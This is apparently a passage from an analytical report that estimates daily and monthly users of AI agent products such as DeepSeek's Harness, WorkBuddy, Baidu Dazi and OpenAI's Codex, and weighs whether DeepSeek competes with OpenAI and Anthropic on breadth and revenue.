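WorkBuddy almost certainly had more daily users than Harness. It would be well ahead even if its average user opened it on only two days a month, and Xsignal's data for August show 19.5 uses per user, according to 杜 and colleagues. Qwen Office was also almost certainly ahead if the October figure is right. If the September figure is closer, whether it was ahead depends on how often people used it.

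Xsignal's data also give a maximum for Baidu Dazi's daily users. The average user opened it 4.7 times in August, and so was active on at most 4.7 days. If that was still true in September, QuestMobile's 9.77 million monthly users would amount to at most 1.53 million a day. The true number was probably well below that, because some people must have opened the agent several times in one day. Harness therefore probably had more daily users in early November than Baidu Dazi had in September. But this estimate combines data from two trackers, and Baidu Dazi may have grown in October.

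Harness looks much smaller when the figures compared are from closer dates. It had 271,000 daily users in the week to September 30, while Baidu Dazi averaged at least 326,000 in September and WorkBuddy at least 1.08 million. Harness reached its November position through five weeks of very fast growth.

The whole market was also growing. QuestMobile's total for office AI products rose 84.4 percent from July to October, to 193 million monthly users. OpenAI's agents grew from about 20 million weekly users in late August to more than 35 million in late September. Some of Harness's new users may have come because more people were trying agents of every kind, though Harness grew much faster than the market.

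### Developer tools, office assistants and personal agents

The products in these comparisons do different jobs, which affects how often people use them. A developer tool such as Claude Code writes and tests software. An office assistant such as WorkBuddy works on documents, spreadsheets and presentations. A personal agent keeps track of its owner's affairs and continues working between conversations. In *Vibe Check*, Shipper (2026) placed OpenAI's Dots in this last group, alongside Meta's Muse, Grok Bots and OpenClaw.

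Suppose three products each have 10 million monthly users. Developers use the first on all 22 working days of a 30-day month, office workers use the second once a week, and the third is a personal agent that checks its owners' email every morning. The developer tool averages 7.3 million daily users and the office assistant 1.3 million. The personal agent has 10 million if automatic work counts as activity, however rarely most owners open it.

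Harness doesn't fit neatly into one group. DeepSeek aimed the August preview at developers, but TechNode's *Against Claude Cowork, DeepSeek opens its open-source Harness to developers* (2026) described Harness as a competitor to Cowork, an office assistant. The desktop release made Harness more useful for office work. It can also run scheduled tasks, as a personal agent does.

Codex has broadened in a similar way. About 20 percent of its users in June were knowledge workers rather than developers, and OpenAI reported that their number was growing more than three times as fast as the number of developers. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, with the fastest growth outside software development. Codex and ChatGPT Work combined are therefore a fairer comparison for Harness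 than a pure coding tool.

OpenAI's Dots can't yet be compared with Harness. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users across all its products but no number for Dots. OpenAI first offered Dots only to Pro and Business Premium subscribers, according to 赛博禅心's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026).

### Whether DeepSeek is challenging OpenAI and Anthropic

Bloomberg wrote that DeepSeek is trying to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic on the range of applications that use its technology, as well as on the quality and price of its models, according to Zhang's article in Global Times. The company's openness to plugins and other firms' products supports this account of its strategy. The analysts in Zhang's article were more cautious, expecting DeepSeek to compete with the two companies on the breadth of its ecosystem if it could keep its core users.

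The user figures support a modest version of the claim. In under three months DeepSeek built an agent with more than a million daily users, which makes it a serious competitor in China's market. But OpenAI's agents had several times as many users, and there is no recent user count for Anthropic's. DeepSeek can also promote Harness to users of its chatbot app, which had 123 million monthly users in September according to 观点新媒体's *QuestMobile：9月AI综合助手用户达11.57亿 同比增长44%* (2026), but OpenAI can promote its agents to ten times as many people.

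The number of users is also weak evidence of breadth, since a million people could all use an agent for the same task. DeepSeek's best evidence of breadth is its count of about 35,000 third-party plugins, but many of these only add a function to Harness, so they aren't comparable to full applications. A proper comparison would require data on how many different applications people regularly use on each platform.

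OpenAI is pursuing breadth too. On September 29, the day of Harness's desktop release, the company let developers build full applications inside ChatGPT and opened a marketplace where companies can buy software from 32 partners. It also published the source code of the harness behind Codex, ChatGPT Work and Dots, 赛博禅心 reported. Both OpenAI and DeepSeek now have open-source harnesses, but DeepSeek also lets others download its models.

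Tian Feng, the analyst who compared Harness to a "digital employee", told Global Times that usage indicators "certainly cannot replace profitability". In August OpenAI's Codex had about 20 million weekly users and was growing four times as fast as Anthropic's Claude Code, according to 虎嗅's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026). Yet at the end of July Anthropic had the higher annualized revenue, at about $65 billion against just over $40 billion for OpenAI. These totals cover all of each company's products, so they don't show which agent earned more.

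Harness probably brings in far less revenue than Claude Code. At off-peak list prices, its users' tokens on November 4 were worth roughly $670,000, or about $245 million a year at that level of use. 虎嗅 reported that Claude Code's annualised revenue had passed $14 billion by June. Even if Harness users paid peak prices all day and only 90 percent of their tokens came from the cache, the annual value would be about $1.3 billion. DeepSeek's low prices explain part of the gap and may also have helped Harness grow so quickly. These figures don't measure either product's profit.

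Rapid growth doesn't show that users stay, either. Suppose 308,000 new people start using Harness each day, use it daily for five days and then quit. Harness would have 1.54 million daily users, but the count would fall to zero within five days if new people stopped coming.

Baidu Dazi's monthly users tripled in August, but the average user spent only two and a half minutes in it that month, according to 杜 and colleagues. Harness users average 60 million tokens a day, which suggests much heavier use, at least on the days they open it. To show that users return, DeepSeek would need to publish the share of new users who are still active several weeks later.
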